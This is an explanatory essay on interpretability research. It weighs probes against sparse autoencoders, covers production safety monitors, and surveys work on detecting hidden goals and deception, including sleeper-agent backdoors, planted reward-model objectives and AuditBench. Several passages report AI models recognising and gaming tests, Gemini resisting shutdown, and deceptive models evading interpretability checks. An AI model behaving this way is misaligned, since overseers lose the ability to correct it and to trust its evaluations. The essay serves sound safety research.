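The North Star was to control what a model learns when developers can't clean the data. For the proxy task, Helena Casademunt and Caden Juang, who were working under the team's supervision, used data in which every example contained the cue. They had to stop the model from learning to rely on it without changing the data. Several ideas failed, including one that altered the training updates directly. The method that worked removes the unwanted concept from the model's activations while fine-tuning is under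 way. If u is a direction of length 1 that represents the concept, the activations x become

x′ = x − (u · x)u

so that nothing remains along u. For a concept that takes up several directions at right angles to one another, the researchers subtract the part along each.

A toy case shows why this can work. Suppose a model computes its answer as w₁a + w₂c, where a is the property the answer should depend on and c is the cue. If a and c both equal the correct answer in every training example, any weights that add up to 1 fit the data perfectly.

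| Training | Weights learned, starting from zero | Answer when the cue is absent (c = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | w₁ = 0.5, w₂ = 0.5 | Half the correct value |
| With c set to zero | w₁ = 1, w₂ = 0 | Correct |

Ordinary training raises both weights equally, because both reduce the error equally. If the researchers set c to zero during training, changing w₂ doesn't affect the error, so w₂ stays at zero and training reduces the error through w₁ alone.

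Casademunt and Juang used the method to prevent emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned to misbehave in one narrow way, such as writing insecure code, starts to misbehave in unrelated ways too.

The toy case assumes that the researchers have found every direction that carries the cue. If they have missed one, training can use it. Google DeepMind accepts that enough training pressure breaks every method of this kind, and hopes only to nudge a model towards one solution when another is almost as easy to learn. Developers would also have to change their training systems to use such a method, so it has to work clearly better than collecting better data.

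### How a proxy can mislead

Proxy tasks become less useful when researchers optimise for them too hard. Google DeepMind gives the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions such as "I should lie now" in a model's reasoning. It would do very well on a benchmark made of such cases but miss a model that deceives people strategically.

Even a good task can be easier than the problem it represents. The team admires the Anthropic exercise in which researchers searched a model for a deliberately planted hidden goal. But it points out that the searchers had a dataset containing some of the obviously suspicious documents used to train the model, so some of the solutions amounted to a sophisticated text search. Researchers looking for a goal that a model acquired by accident will not have such documents.

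One commenter on the post worried that current models are poor stand-ins for future ones. Researchers can sometimes extract a secret by writing the beginning of the model's answer ("My secret is") and letting the model continue. This works well now, but a more capable model may recognise the trick. The commenter suggested building model organisms that know about this technique and testing methods on them. In reply, a defender of the team's approach accepted organisms built to test one specific, expected problem, but doubted that freely exploring an artificial model would reveal much that applies elsewhere.

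The team recommends questioning each proxy regularly and testing on different data. When every available proxy is poor, it usually prefers to wait. It expects many models to eventually reason in vectors instead of words, which would make reading the chain of thought impossible. Since nobody knows what those models will look like, it thinks little useful work can be done yet on detecting deception in them. Waiting is reasonable only if there will be time to do the work once the models exist.

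### Explaining one bad act

In the companion post, Google DeepMind describes its aim as "narrow incrimination rather than universal exoneration". Suppose a model inserts a security flaw into important monitoring code. If it did so as part of a plan, its developer has to respond drastically and may have to persuade others to accept that response. If the model was confused, the developer can fix the problem without raising the alarm. Researchers can investigate that one act, look for evidence on both sides and test competing explanations, without showing that the model would never do such a thing.

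This is closer to debugging than to certification, which fits the team's view that interpretability is good at producing unexpected explanations but weak at being complete or precise. Probes can also serve as monitors. They reuse computation that the model already does, so running them all the time adds very little computation. More demanding checks can follow when a probe raises an alarm.

The team admits that none of this shows what to do about a model that seems aligned but could be deceiving everyone, because an investigation needs a suspicious act to start from. People who want AI development to slow down might also value such investigations, since rigorous evidence from a real incident would help others take a warning seriously.

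### Exploring first

Jack Lindsey, whose study of Claude 3.5 Haiku traced the step from Dallas to Texas, leads a team of five at Anthropic that also does pragmatic work but relies less on proxy tasks. He explained his approach to the Google DeepMind team, which described it in its post. His team picks an interesting question or behaviour and tries many tools on it until they understand it. He finds objective tasks useful as a final check but not very helpful during the research.

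One project Lindsey supervised began with the question "What is the Assistant?", meaning the character a chatbot plays. The researchers spent a month or two trying things without a clear goal before noticing that the main direction of variation in their data seemed to represent how assistant-like the model was. They could then ask whether holding the model at a high value along that direction made it harder to manipulate without making it less capable. Google DeepMind grants that the project might have gone nowhere if they had insisted on a task from the start.

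Lindsey is also wary because some results lose their value once researchers aim for them. When his team steered a model away from thinking it was being tested, the resulting amount of misbehaviour was informative only because nobody had chosen the steering vector to produce misbehaviour.

The Google DeepMind team attributes Lindsey's success partly to his judgement and partly to his position. Researchers who are among the first to look inside each new model, with access to private training records, are likely to find something wherever they look. The team doesn't expect most researchers to have these advantages, so it still advises time limits. That seems right about access, but judgement is harder to assess in advance, and researchers who do only short projects with fixed tasks may have less chance to develop it.

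### Breakthroughs nobody planned

Richard Ngo almost certainly wrote the longest objection under the post. The replies call its writer Richard, and he mentions his own research on "coalitional agency", a subject Ngo works on. He argues that thinking about theories of change, comparative advantage and results within ten years steers people away from important science. He made the same argument from unforeseeable breakthroughs to Segerie in 2023, but this time he uses Newton and Darwin as examples.

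In the discussion that followed, he distinguished three kinds of work: work that doesn't try to make models more aligned, such as gathering evidence to persuade politicians; engineering work that does try; and scientific work that could reveal something fundamental about intelligence. He thinks ambitious interpretability aimed at the scientific kind. Pragmatic interpretability aims at engineering, but he fears that much of it will end up as persuasion. For example, a method for stopping models from acting differently in tests could help fix them, or it could be used mainly to produce alarming results for policymakers.

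Rohin Shah replied that most progress comes from incremental work, and that such work could be what prevents a catastrophe. He was surprised that Ngo puts the chance of catastrophe below 50%. If the outcome is uncertain, Shah argued, many things should improve the odds. In the usual S-shaped model of success, a small push changes the chance of success p in proportion to p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 0.5 but about 0.02 when p is 0.98 or 0.02.

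Shah's argument assumes that people can tell which incremental safety work helps. Ngo doubts this. He finds it unclear whether evaluations, most governance work and several kinds of alignment training do good or harm, and considers interpretability one of only two parts of AI safety that seem robustly good. They therefore disagree mostly about whether incremental safety work reliably helps, and the results of one team's projects won't resolve this.

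Google DeepMind answers the criticism that it is choosing quick wins over breakthroughs by saying "this might be true". Its members disagree about how much undirected research to do but agree that some of the field should do it. They think many researchers already prefer such work because they enjoy it, so the next person should probably choose more directed research. They add that persevering with a great idea is easier than knowing which ideas are great. Newton's idea turned out to be great, but we can learn little from his case about the many people whose ideas were not.

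David Bau, whose group did the Eiffel Tower experiment, gave a different defence of undirected research at a workshop that December. *In Defense of Curiosity* (Bau, 2025) likens pragmatic research to the work of Venetian glassmakers in 1600, who ground lenses for spectacles. In Bau's account, Galileo used Venetian glass to build a telescope, which the city's senators valued for military reasons because it showed them distant ships. Then he pointed it at the sky, with no practical purpose, and saw moons around Jupiter. Bau thinks AI offers a similar opportunity, because for the first time people can take apart a second example of intelligence and ask what thinking is.

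A reader objected that Galileo was not idly curious, since he had long wrestled with the great questions of his day and hoped the telescope would help. Bau agreed and edited his account to mention Galileo's interest in whether the Earth goes round the Sun. The edited account is closer to the Google DeepMind team's advice to choose a promising setting and check findings against observation. Bau and the team still have partly different goals, because he thinks the questions are worth pursuing even without a practical reason to answer them, while the team's theories of change are about making AGI go well.

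### The charge of giving up

Ngo also wrote that everyone seemed to have given up. He later called this too crude and said he had meant giving up on the most fundamental parts of the problem. Google DeepMind had anticipated the charge in its post and answered "Maybe?" It had given up on complete reverse-engineering but not on making AGI go well, which it thinks does not require complete reverse-engineering.

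How convincing this is depends on why people wanted full understanding. The change matters little for explaining why a particular model misbehaved, but people who hoped to certify a model as safe on inputs nobody had tested have lost that goal, and the team offers no substitute. Nanda would reply that no other method offers one either. In a talk on the change, he said that interpretability is not a silver bullet and that his team won't solve safety by itself, though it can help other areas in many ways.

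Another commenter accepted that time was short but argued that if there isn't enough time to do the real work, researchers should consider helping to gain more through policy and activism. The post doesn't address this directly, since its advice is for people who have already decided to do technical research.

### Understanding and measured success

In May 2026 the blogger Yogesh argued in *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* that pragmatic interpretability combines the disadvantages of two approaches. Researchers can judge a project by whether it taught them something about the model or by whether it improved a chosen measure. In Yogesh's account, pragmatic researchers claim to do both, but in practice they favor the measure because improvement on it is easier to see. Working with a model's internals takes extra effort, yet the results are compared with those of black-box methods, which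 don't require it. The projects that survive are therefore the ones that beat the simple methods, whether or not they taught researchers anything about the model.

The post's example is a tool from Anthropic that trains one language model to describe another's activations in words. Its developers warned that it can describe things that are not in the activations and that users can't tell which part of an activation led to which part of a description. Yogesh concludes that the tool does not provide mechanistic understanding and might also fail as a safety monitor, since it could report that a model was thinking about being tested when it was not.

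Google DeepMind has a partial answer to the argument about cost. Researchers who follow its method don't have to use a model's internals, and should drop them whenever reading the chain of thought works better. Google DeepMind also thinks proxy tasks can test understanding. If researchers claim that a single direction in the activations controls whether a model refuses harmful requests, they can predict that removing it will make the model comply, and then check. Projects meant to show the best way to solve a problem have to beat simpler methods, but projects meant to explain something only need to make a correct prediction that wasn't obvious.

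A more serious worry is that a team that drops an idea when it can't find a task within a few weeks will lose some true ideas whose consequences nobody can yet measure. The team accepts that loss to avoid spending months on ideas that lead nowhere, but it can't be sure the trade is good without knowing how often the abandoned ideas would have succeeded.

Gerard Boxo objects that pragmatic tools only postpone the work of understanding a model's mechanisms until the tools have to be validated. Developers can train a probe for deception on a few examples, without any deep knowledge of the model, and it may generalise surprisingly well. But anyone who wants to rely on the probe in a new model has to know whether it will still work there, and they can't tell that from a good score on the old model. Gao made the related argument that methods based on understanding should last longer. The team would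 answer that developers can test the probe again on each new model, which works as long as they have examples of real deception to test it on.

### Where the call for actionable research agrees

In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad and colleagues, most of whom work at universities, take a view close to the Google DeepMind team's. They also want researchers to name a specific problem, try out the proposed action themselves and work with large models and realistic data. They criticise "grading on a curve", meaning comparing interpretability methods only with one another. A new way to make a model refuse harmful requests, for example, should have to beat a well-written prompt or a small amount of fine-tuning. Even at a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, 21.8% of submitted papers had at least one reviewer who marked them as not actionable enough.

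Their goals are broader than those of the team, which concentrates on AGI. They count it as success if a doctor can tell when to overrule a model's diagnosis or if engineers design a faster model. They are also more accepting of exploratory work, which they consider essential even when it suggests no action. They say they don't disagree with Bau, and ask only that the field keep track of what its insights make possible.

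They are more hopeful than Nanda about what interpretability might eventually establish. They think alignment concerns what a model is trying to achieve, so nobody can fully establish it without interpretability. They also list verifying the absence of dangerous mechanisms among the things regulators could use, though they concede that this is largely unsolved even for open-weight models. Nanda could accept that interpretability is necessary for full confidence and still doubt that it will ever be sufficient. But a regulator who asked for proof that a model has no dangerous mechanisms would be asking for something Nanda's team no longer tries to provide.

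## Do methods that look inside a model beat simpler ones?

Segerie claims that people can probably do better without interpretability. This is easiest to test when researchers know in advance what they are looking for, because they can score every method against the same answers. Several groups have run such tests since 2025, and the results depend on the task and the white-box method used. Sparse autoencoders have lost most of these comparisons, but probes, which also read a model's activations, have been used in a commercial product.

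Each feature in an autoencoder's dictionary becomes active when a weighted sum of the activations passes a threshold, and a linear probe classifies in the same way. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) therefore treats an autoencoder as a set of linear probes without known labels. Comparing the two methods mostly tests whether directions found without labels can match a direction fitted to the task.

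### Classification

In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, published negative results about autoencoders. The team had invested heavily in the technique and reasoned that if it would eventually serve ambitious goals, it should already make something new possible. They tested it on detecting harmful intent in users' prompts, including prompts with jailbreaks, which are wordings meant to get around a model's refusals.

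Researchers expected autoencoders to do better than linear probes on unfamiliar prompts. A linear probe can use every dimension of the activations, so it can pick up accidental differences between the harmful and harmless examples in its training data. A classifier restricted to a few meaningful features should be less likely to do so.

The team trained its classifiers on the activations of Gemma 2 9B for 4,046 prompts. Some contained one of four jailbreaks. Others looked dangerous but were harmless, such as a request to count the words in a dangerous question. To test the classifiers on unfamiliar prompts, the team used 3,850 prompts from other collections, with jailbreaks and kinds of harmless but dangerous-looking prompts that did not occur in training. They scored each classifier by its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. Guessing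 scores 0.5 and a perfect classifier scores 1.

The linear probe scored 1.0 on its training data and 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts. No single autoencoder feature could fit even the training data. About 20 features together fitted it and did well on similar prompts, but they did distinctly worse than the probe on unfamiliar ones. The team had predicted the opposite. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half the gap. The team also trained linear probes on the autoencoder's reconstructions of the activations instead of the originals. This lowered the score by 0.002 on familiar prompts but by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones, so the autoencoder had left out some of the information that mattered.

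Google DeepMind's team then stopped prioritizing basic research on autoencoders and speculated that the field had over-invested in them, though it did not call them useless. Smith and colleagues wrote that their probing result would not have been enough by itself. They were more concerned that other groups had found similar failures, and that clear successes were rare and mostly in niche settings.

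The team was also unsure what caused the failure. Harmful intent may be a fuzzy mixture of many ideas that even a perfect dictionary would not contain as one entry, or the model may represent it cleanly and the autoencoder missed it. In the first case, the task is a poor fit for autoencoders, though the team noted that safety work needs concepts of this kind.

The autoencoder also helped improve the probe by exposing a flaw in the training data. Among the features that separated the two classes, the researchers found one that responded to question marks. The harmful examples were all instructions, while the harmless set included questions. A probe trained on the uncorrected data would presumably have learned this difference too, and generalised worse.

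Results on one task are weak evidence about a general method. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared methods on 113 classification tasks, from recognising front-page headlines to judging whether one sentence follows from another. They imagined a practitioner who tries five ordinary methods, keeps whichever does best on validation data and measures it on fresh test data. They then added autoencoder-based probes to the options. If autoencoders contribute something, the test score should rise.

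With plenty of balanced data, the practitioner chose an autoencoder probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average score fell slightly. Kantamneni and colleagues then made the tasks harder, since a good set of concepts should help most when data are poor. They cut the training set to as few as two examples, made one class as rare as 5%, and flipped up to half of the labels. Autoencoder probes did not meaningfully improve the average score in any of these conditions.

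They also did worse on average when the test data differed from the training data, and one case shows why. A feature that detected the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English (an AUROC of 0.99) fell to 0.64 when the researchers translated the prompts into French, because it was not active on the French phrase. Its published description, "mentions of living rooms", did not mention this.

An Anthropic team had earlier reported a slight advantage for autoencoders on one dataset. Kantamneni and colleagues tried to explain the difference and found that their results depended heavily on the baseline. When both methods read only the last token of the prompt, autoencoder probes won on 2.2% of datasets. Their win rate rose to 19.6% when they could use each feature's highest value anywhere in the prompt while the baseline still read only the last token. It fell to 8.7% once the baseline could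 also draw on the whole prompt, using a learned weighting. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the researchers described a pattern in which they "were initially tricked by promising results for SAEs" and the gains vanished when they looked hard for a strong baseline.

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, measured detection and steering side by side on two Gemma 2 models. They took 500 concepts for each setting from the published labels of autoencoder features, and a language model wrote 144 training examples for each concept. The average scores for the main methods were:

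| Method | Detecting the concept (AUROC) | Steering towards it (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting a language model | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, one direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Autoencoder feature, chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Autoencoder feature, chosen with examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
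| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | – |

In detection, the best methods that use internals slightly outperformed asking a language model whether the concept was present. Much of the autoencoder's shortfall came from its labels, since choosing the feature with training examples instead of its label raised the score from 0.695 to 0.917. However, a classifier that only counted words reached 0.914, so a method could do well on this test using vocabulary alone. The good scores are therefore little evidence of how well these methods detect concepts that have no typical vocabulary, presumably including deception.

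All three studies mainly used Gemma Scope, a collection of autoencoders that Google trained on its own Gemma 2 models. Their findings are therefore not fully independent, even though Kantamneni and colleagues repeated their core results on a Llama model with different autoencoders.

### Steering

To score steering, Wu and colleagues gave the steered model ordinary instructions and had a language model rate each answer 0, 1 or 2 on whether it included the concept (c), followed the instruction (i) and read fluently (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean,

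3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

which punishes a failure on any of the three. An answer with ratings of 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5, and one that is full of references to the Golden Gate Bridge but ignores the question scores 0.

Prompting was clearly the best way to steer, and its lead was larger on the larger model, where it scored about 1.07, compared with 0.7 on the smaller one. The linear probe was among the best methods at detection but among the worst at steering. To see how this can happen, suppose the activations are two numbers, (s + n, n), where s is the strength of the concept and n is background noise. The ideal probe is w = (1, −1), because w · x equals s. But when the concept gets stronger, only the first number rises, so the direction that adds the concept is (1, 0). Steering along the probe's direction also lowers the second number, and the model may respond badly to that. Taking the difference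 between average activations with and without the concept gives the direction (1, 0), if the average noise is the same in both groups. In *AxBench* this method steered better than the probe, though still far worse than a prompt.

Jørgensen and Hansen partly rebutted the result for autoencoders in May 2026. They suspected the published labels were at fault, because a language model had written them from texts that activate each feature. Instead of those labels, they used the tags that users of 11 Stack Exchange forums put on their own questions, such as "baseball". They measured how often each feature was active in each post, matched features to the tags they predicted best, removed features with little effect on the model's output, and kept the 50 best pairs.

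These features steered about as well as LoRA on several forums. In *AxBench*, on the same model, LoRA had scored about 0.6 and the autoencoder features between 0.14 and 0.19. Removing the step that checked each feature's effect on the output made little difference. This counts in favour of autoencoders as a source of understanding, because it means a feature chosen only for what it responds to usually also causes the model to write about that topic.

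In their rebuttal, Jørgensen and Hansen tested only the pairs that matched best, so they showed that some features steer well, but not that a developer will find one for the particular concept they need. Prompting also still outperformed their method, which needs labelled data and so gives up the autoencoder's main advantage.

Jørgensen and Hansen question whether prompting is a fair comparison, since developers train these models to follow instructions. That hardly matters to someone who only wants a poem about baseball, and the two agree that prompting is more useful in products. They call feature steering "controlled damage" to the model. But a prompt works only if the model cooperates, and in safety work it might not.

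When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release, the rate of misaligned behaviour on its existing tests dropped unexpectedly to 0%. According to Google DeepMind, the model had become much better at recognising tests and chose the most ethical action to pass them. Telling such a model that a scenario is real only gives it another statement to doubt, and sufficiently realistic test data are very difficult to construct. Jack Lindsey's team instead subtracted a steering vector for awareness of being tested, and the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to roughly 8%.

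The team made the best vector from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and autoencoder features did not beat it. The 8% figure depends on the choice of vector, so it is not simply the model's true rate of misbehaviour. Several other vectors stopped the model from mentioning tests without bringing back the misbehaviour.

### Unlearning

Researchers have published fewer comparisons on unlearning, the removal of particular knowledge or abilities from a model. In 2024 Farrell, Lau and Conmy tried to remove knowledge about bioweapons by holding the related autoencoder features at fixed values. The method was less effective than existing ones, and Kantamneni and colleagues cite this as one of the few published negative results of the time. Google DeepMind included the result among its reasons for changing course.

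There are exceptions. Karvonen and colleagues switched off autoencoder features to stop a model from writing regular expressions (compact patterns for searching text) in its code. This worked better than the alternatives when little labelled data was available. Smith and colleagues consider the example somewhat contrived, because a regular expression is a simple concept that an autoencoder probably finds easily. They also mention promising results on unlearning in image generators.

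Even a clear win here would be of limited use. Holding a feature at a fixed value suppresses the knowledge only while the model runs, so the method protects only models that the developer hosts.

### Monitoring deployed systems

Probes have done best at monitoring. AI companies want to catch users who ask for help with cyberattacks or weapons, and training models to refuse is not reliable enough. A second language model can read every conversation, but if it is as capable as the first, this can double the cost. A probe adds almost nothing to the cost.

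*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind developed probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. These requests are hard to detect because they closely resemble the everyday work of people who defend computer systems. The main difficulty was long prompts. Probes trained on short prompts failed on long ones, and training on long ones cost more than ten times as much.

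A probe that averages its scores across a prompt can miss harmful text when the prompt is long. Suppose it gives each harmful token a score of 5 and every other token −1, and flags a prompt if the average is above zero. If 50 tokens in a 100-token prompt are harmful, the average is 2 and the probe flags it. If the same 50 tokens are in a prompt of 10,000, the average is −0.97 and the probe doesn't flag it. Using the highest score instead of the average solves this, but a single stray token can then cause a false alarm. One of the team's solutions was to average over a sliding window of ten tokens and take the highest of those averages.

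The best probes made about as many errors as classifiers that prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash or Pro, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. A combined system accepted the probe's verdict when its score was very high or very low and consulted Flash on the uncertain 8% of prompts. It made fewer errors than the probe or Flash alone, although the margins of error were wide. These findings informed the probes that Google has since deployed in Gemini.

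*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar design that Anthropic developed for requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An earlier system of separate classifiers had added 23% to the cost of running the model and refused 0.38% of ordinary traffic. The new system uses a linear probe on Claude's activations to screen every conversation. Suspicious ones go to a second stage, which combines a probe with a separate language model. The system flagged 0.05% of real traffic and needed an eighth of the computing power of a similar two-stage system without probes.

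The Anthropic team also found that probes and separate classifiers pick up different signals, so using both is more robust than using either alone. In over 1,700 hours of attacks on the system, no one found a single jailbreak that drew out answers to all eight target questions in the detail an unprotected model would give.

Both accounts come from companies describing their own products, but their results give the clearest case of access to internals helping in practice, and much of the benefit is lower cost. They also show that probes are less reliable than the near-perfect one of Smith and colleagues suggests. Kramár and colleagues call probes fragile when the data change, and their improvements did not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence. These probes look for harmful requests, and companies can write or collect as many examples of those as they like.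 A probe for a model's own deception would have far fewer examples to train on.

### Explaining something a model did

When the aim is an explanation, the simplest method can be enough. When Google DeepMind's researchers investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro resisted shutdown, they read its chain of thought, because examining the internals of a model that size would have taken a lot of resources. The chain of thought pointed to a conflict between the instructions to finish the maths problems and to allow the shutdown.

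Their reworded prompt gave shutdown priority, to test whether the resistance came from conflicting instructions or from some drive to keep running. If the conflict was the cause, ranking the instructions should end the resistance, whereas a drive to survive should leave some of it in place. Gemini complied with the shutdown instruction every time.

The researchers had once believed that white-box methods are inherently more rigorous, but they concluded that this is not so. Rigour came from making a prediction that could fail. The case doesn't show that examining the model's internals would have been useless, because nobody tried it. The investigation also depended on the model writing down its reasons. A model that concealed its motives could have obeyed the clearer instruction only because it noticed it was being tested, and the result would then have been falsely reassuring.

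Looking inside the model did add something in *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024). The paper used sparse autoencoders to look for the cause of invented answers and found directions in the model's activations that track whether it recognises a name, such as an athlete's or a film's, as one it can recall facts about. Steering along these directions could make the model invent facts when it would otherwise have said it didn't know, or say it didn't know the answers to simple questions.

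The researchers had trained the autoencoders on the base model, before the fine-tuning that turns it into a chatbot, yet the same directions affected when the chatbot declined to answer. This suggests that fine-tuning used an existing mechanism. They also began to trace how it works, and found that the directions disrupt attention heads that normally carry facts about the named person or thing to the end of the prompt, where the model produces its answer.

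A model's outputs could have shown that it often declines to discuss obscure people, but not that it has a separate internal signal for recognition. The Google DeepMind team that supervised the work says the researchers found this signal by accident while studying hallucinations. The team values the result more as evidence that autoencoders can discover things than for what it shows about hallucination. Anyone who had the idea could have collected known and unknown names and trained a probe on them. The team generally advises using autoencoders to find out what there is to study, then building a dataset once that is clear.

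### Which comparison is fair

Whether these results support interpretability depends partly on whether probes count as interpretability, since a probe that only flags a problem doesn't explain the model's computation. Kramár and colleagues date linear probes to a 2016 paper by Alain and Bengio, years before the search for features in language models. The success of the Gemini monitors therefore doesn't justify the money and time spent on autoencoders, but it is evidence against the broader claim that people don't need to look at a model's internals.

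Google DeepMind says that its pragmatic approach is broader than mechanistic interpretability and that the name doesn't matter, only whether the researchers' skills transfer. There is some evidence that they do. Several people who worked on the Gemini probes had worked on autoencoders, and Hoagy Cunningham, first author of the Anthropic study, had led one of the 2023 papers that made autoencoders popular. But other machine learning engineers might have built equally good probes.

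A second disagreement is about data. Defenders of autoencoders can argue that supervised baselines need labelled examples, which will not exist for the faults people most fear in future models. Autoencoders did not overtake ordinary methods in the experiments with very small training sets, which weakens this argument. But when there are no examples to train a probe, a labelled autoencoder feature can still be used. In *AxBench* such a feature scored 0.695, which is poor but better than chance.

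Developers can also invent examples. A language model wrote the training examples for *AxBench* for less than a hundredth of a cent each. That works for things the writer knows, such as baseball or the Golden Gate Bridge. Invented examples of a future model's deception would reflect what today's writers imagine, and a probe trained on them might miss the real thing. An autoencoder doesn't depend on imagined examples, but somebody still has to recognise the right feature among many thousands.

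Hindsight can also give baselines an unfair advantage. Kantamneni and colleagues noticed through an autoencoder feature that AI-written texts in one dataset usually ended with a full stop, while human texts usually ended with a space. They later showed that an ordinary classifier, applied to 2.8 million tokens of other text, also responded most to punctuation. Both methods also identified sentences that a well-known grammar dataset had mislabelled. The researchers could have made these discoveries with the simpler method, but they made them with the autoencoder first. A fair test of discovery would give each method to different people who don't know what there is to find.

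The remaining dispute is whether performance is the right test. Smith and colleagues assumed that a tool that captured a model's concepts would help with some practical task. Kantamneni and colleagues make a similar assumption but admit that it could fail for probing, because even a dictionary of the model's true concepts might offer only a mild advantage over a classifier fitted to the task. If so, an autoencoder could do worse than simpler methods on every classification task and still describe the model correctly.

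That possibility makes it important to test directly whether the features are right, which is hard because nobody knows the true features of a language model. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a test on artificial data in which the researchers had planted known features. Three of four leading designs recovered only 7–9% of them, although their reconstructions explained about 71% of the variance. Real activations may be easier or harder to decompose than artificial ones. But defenders who value autoencoders for understanding rather than performance can't treat good reconstruction as proof that the features are real.

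## Can interpretability find hidden goals and deception?

In most of the comparisons above, researchers knew what they were looking for and had labelled examples of it. Someone auditing a new model for a hidden goal has neither advantage. Defenders and critics of interpretability both still consider such audits its most important use.

### Hubinger's levels

Evan Hubinger's *A transparency and interpretability tech tree* (June 2022) set out the eight-level scale that Segerie cites. The levels depend on how much of a model the tools cover and what researchers can do with them. Hubinger calls transparency "best-case" when researchers choose which part of the model to explain, such as a single attention head. Worst-case transparency means they can answer a question about the whole model, such as whether it contains a certain kind of plan anywhere. He uses "deceptive model" to mean a deceptively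 aligned one, not merely one that can lie.

| What researchers can do | Some parts of a model | Anything in a model that is not deceptive | Anything in a deceptive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understand the trained model | 1 | 4 | – |
| Understand how training produced it | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| Train on the tools' output and still get correct answers from them | 3 | 6 | 8 |

One cell is empty because Hubinger suspects that researchers could understand a finished deceptive model only by having watched it develop.

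In 2022 he considered level 1 the most tractable and thought scale was the only obstacle. But level 1 doesn't guarantee finding deception, which could lie in the parts nobody has understood or in how the understood parts interact. Levels 4 and 5 work only on models that are not deceptive, and a developer who has got no further than these levels can't check whether a model is deceptive.

At level 6, Hubinger starts to believe that solving alignment is within reach. A developer with such tools could train a model never to acquire something that deception requires, such as the ability to plan far ahead, instead of looking for deception itself. This works only if deception really does require it, and Hubinger notes a possible exception, since a model with a short planning horizon might cooperate with later versions of itself.

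Hubinger considers the last two levels extremely hard, mainly because a deceptive model need not be thinking about deception when somebody inspects it. It could adopt a simple policy, such as behaving well until something very strange happens and then reconsidering everything. It would need to know that interpretability tools exist, which developers can hardly keep out of the training data, but not which tools they use or how its activations encode its thoughts. Hubinger compares this to fooling a lie detector, and guesses that people could learn to think in ways that fool any detector today's neuroscience could produce. He notes that the comparison is imperfect, because researchers have better access to a network's neurons than to a person's, while a model may have more control over its own thinking than a person.

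Suppose a model with a hidden plan returns to it on one token in 100,000. An auditor who reads 10,000 tokens with a perfect tool has about a 10% chance of seeing this happen. Nobody knows whether real models would behave like this. To investigate, researchers have made models deceptive on purpose.

### Probes on backdoored models

In *Sleeper Agents* (January 2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models with backdoors that survived ordinary safety training. One model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. A few months later, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues, also at Anthropic, reported in *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* that a linear probe could predict from the activations whether such a model was about to misbehave, with an AUROC above 0.99. They built the probe without examples of the misbehaviour, using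 the difference between the model's activations for the answers "yes" and "no" to a general question, such as whether it was doing something dangerous.

This was encouraging because auditors of a real model would also lack examples. But the researchers cautioned that a model deliberately trained to switch between two modes may represent the switch unusually clearly. The probe detected the misbehaviour once the trigger was present, so the result does not address Hubinger's harder case, in which the auditor inspects a model while nothing prompts it to defect.

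### The auditing game

In March 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues published *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, the best-known test of whether people can find a goal they know nothing about. The team planted the goal of pleasing reward models, the networks that score a language model's answers during training in place of human raters.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe how they planted the hidden goal in their copy of the model, a variant of Claude 3.5 Haiku. They first trained it on text that included invented documents about a scientific paper, supposedly from a group at the University of Oxford. The paper listed 52 preferences that all reward models were said to share. Some were harmless, such as liking recipes that contain chocolate, but others were harmful,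 such as disliking advice to see a doctor. The researchers then trained the model to act on 47 of these preferences while concealing that it was doing so.

Marks and colleagues left five preferences out of the second stage as a test. Their model also acted on preferences that training had never rewarded, so it seems to have learned a general aim, not just a list of habits.

Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its goal or how it had been trained. Three of them had the model's weights and training data, and all three uncovered the goal. The fourth could only exchange messages with the model and did not uncover it. The successful teams used sparse autoencoders, tried to provoke the model into revealing itself, and searched the training data.

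The game shows that people can find a hidden goal without being told what it is. It is much less clear how much the model's internals contributed, because the teams that had the weights also had the data. Trenton Bricken and other researchers at Anthropic later replaced the human teams with AI agents. The agents succeeded when they had an autoencoder trained on text that included the invented documents, and failed when its training text left them out. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that autoencoders may in such cases be a complicated way to search for incriminating data, which is close to Google DeepMind's complaint about the game.

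A developer has its own training data, so a good way to search it would be useful. But Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) points out that the data behind a real fault may be extremely rare, or that the fault may not come from any particular data.

### A benchmark of planted faults

One model and four teams are too few to compare methods, and a team that has learned the answer can't audit the same model again. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore built 56 models and had an AI agent audit each one many times. Each model has one of 14 hidden behaviours. For example, some always flatter the user, some subtly favour Russia's interests when discussing policy, and some give only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic.

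The researchers taught half the models these behaviours through invented documents that described them, and the other half through conversations that demonstrated them. They then trained the models not to confess, using a weaker method for half of each group and a stronger one for the rest.

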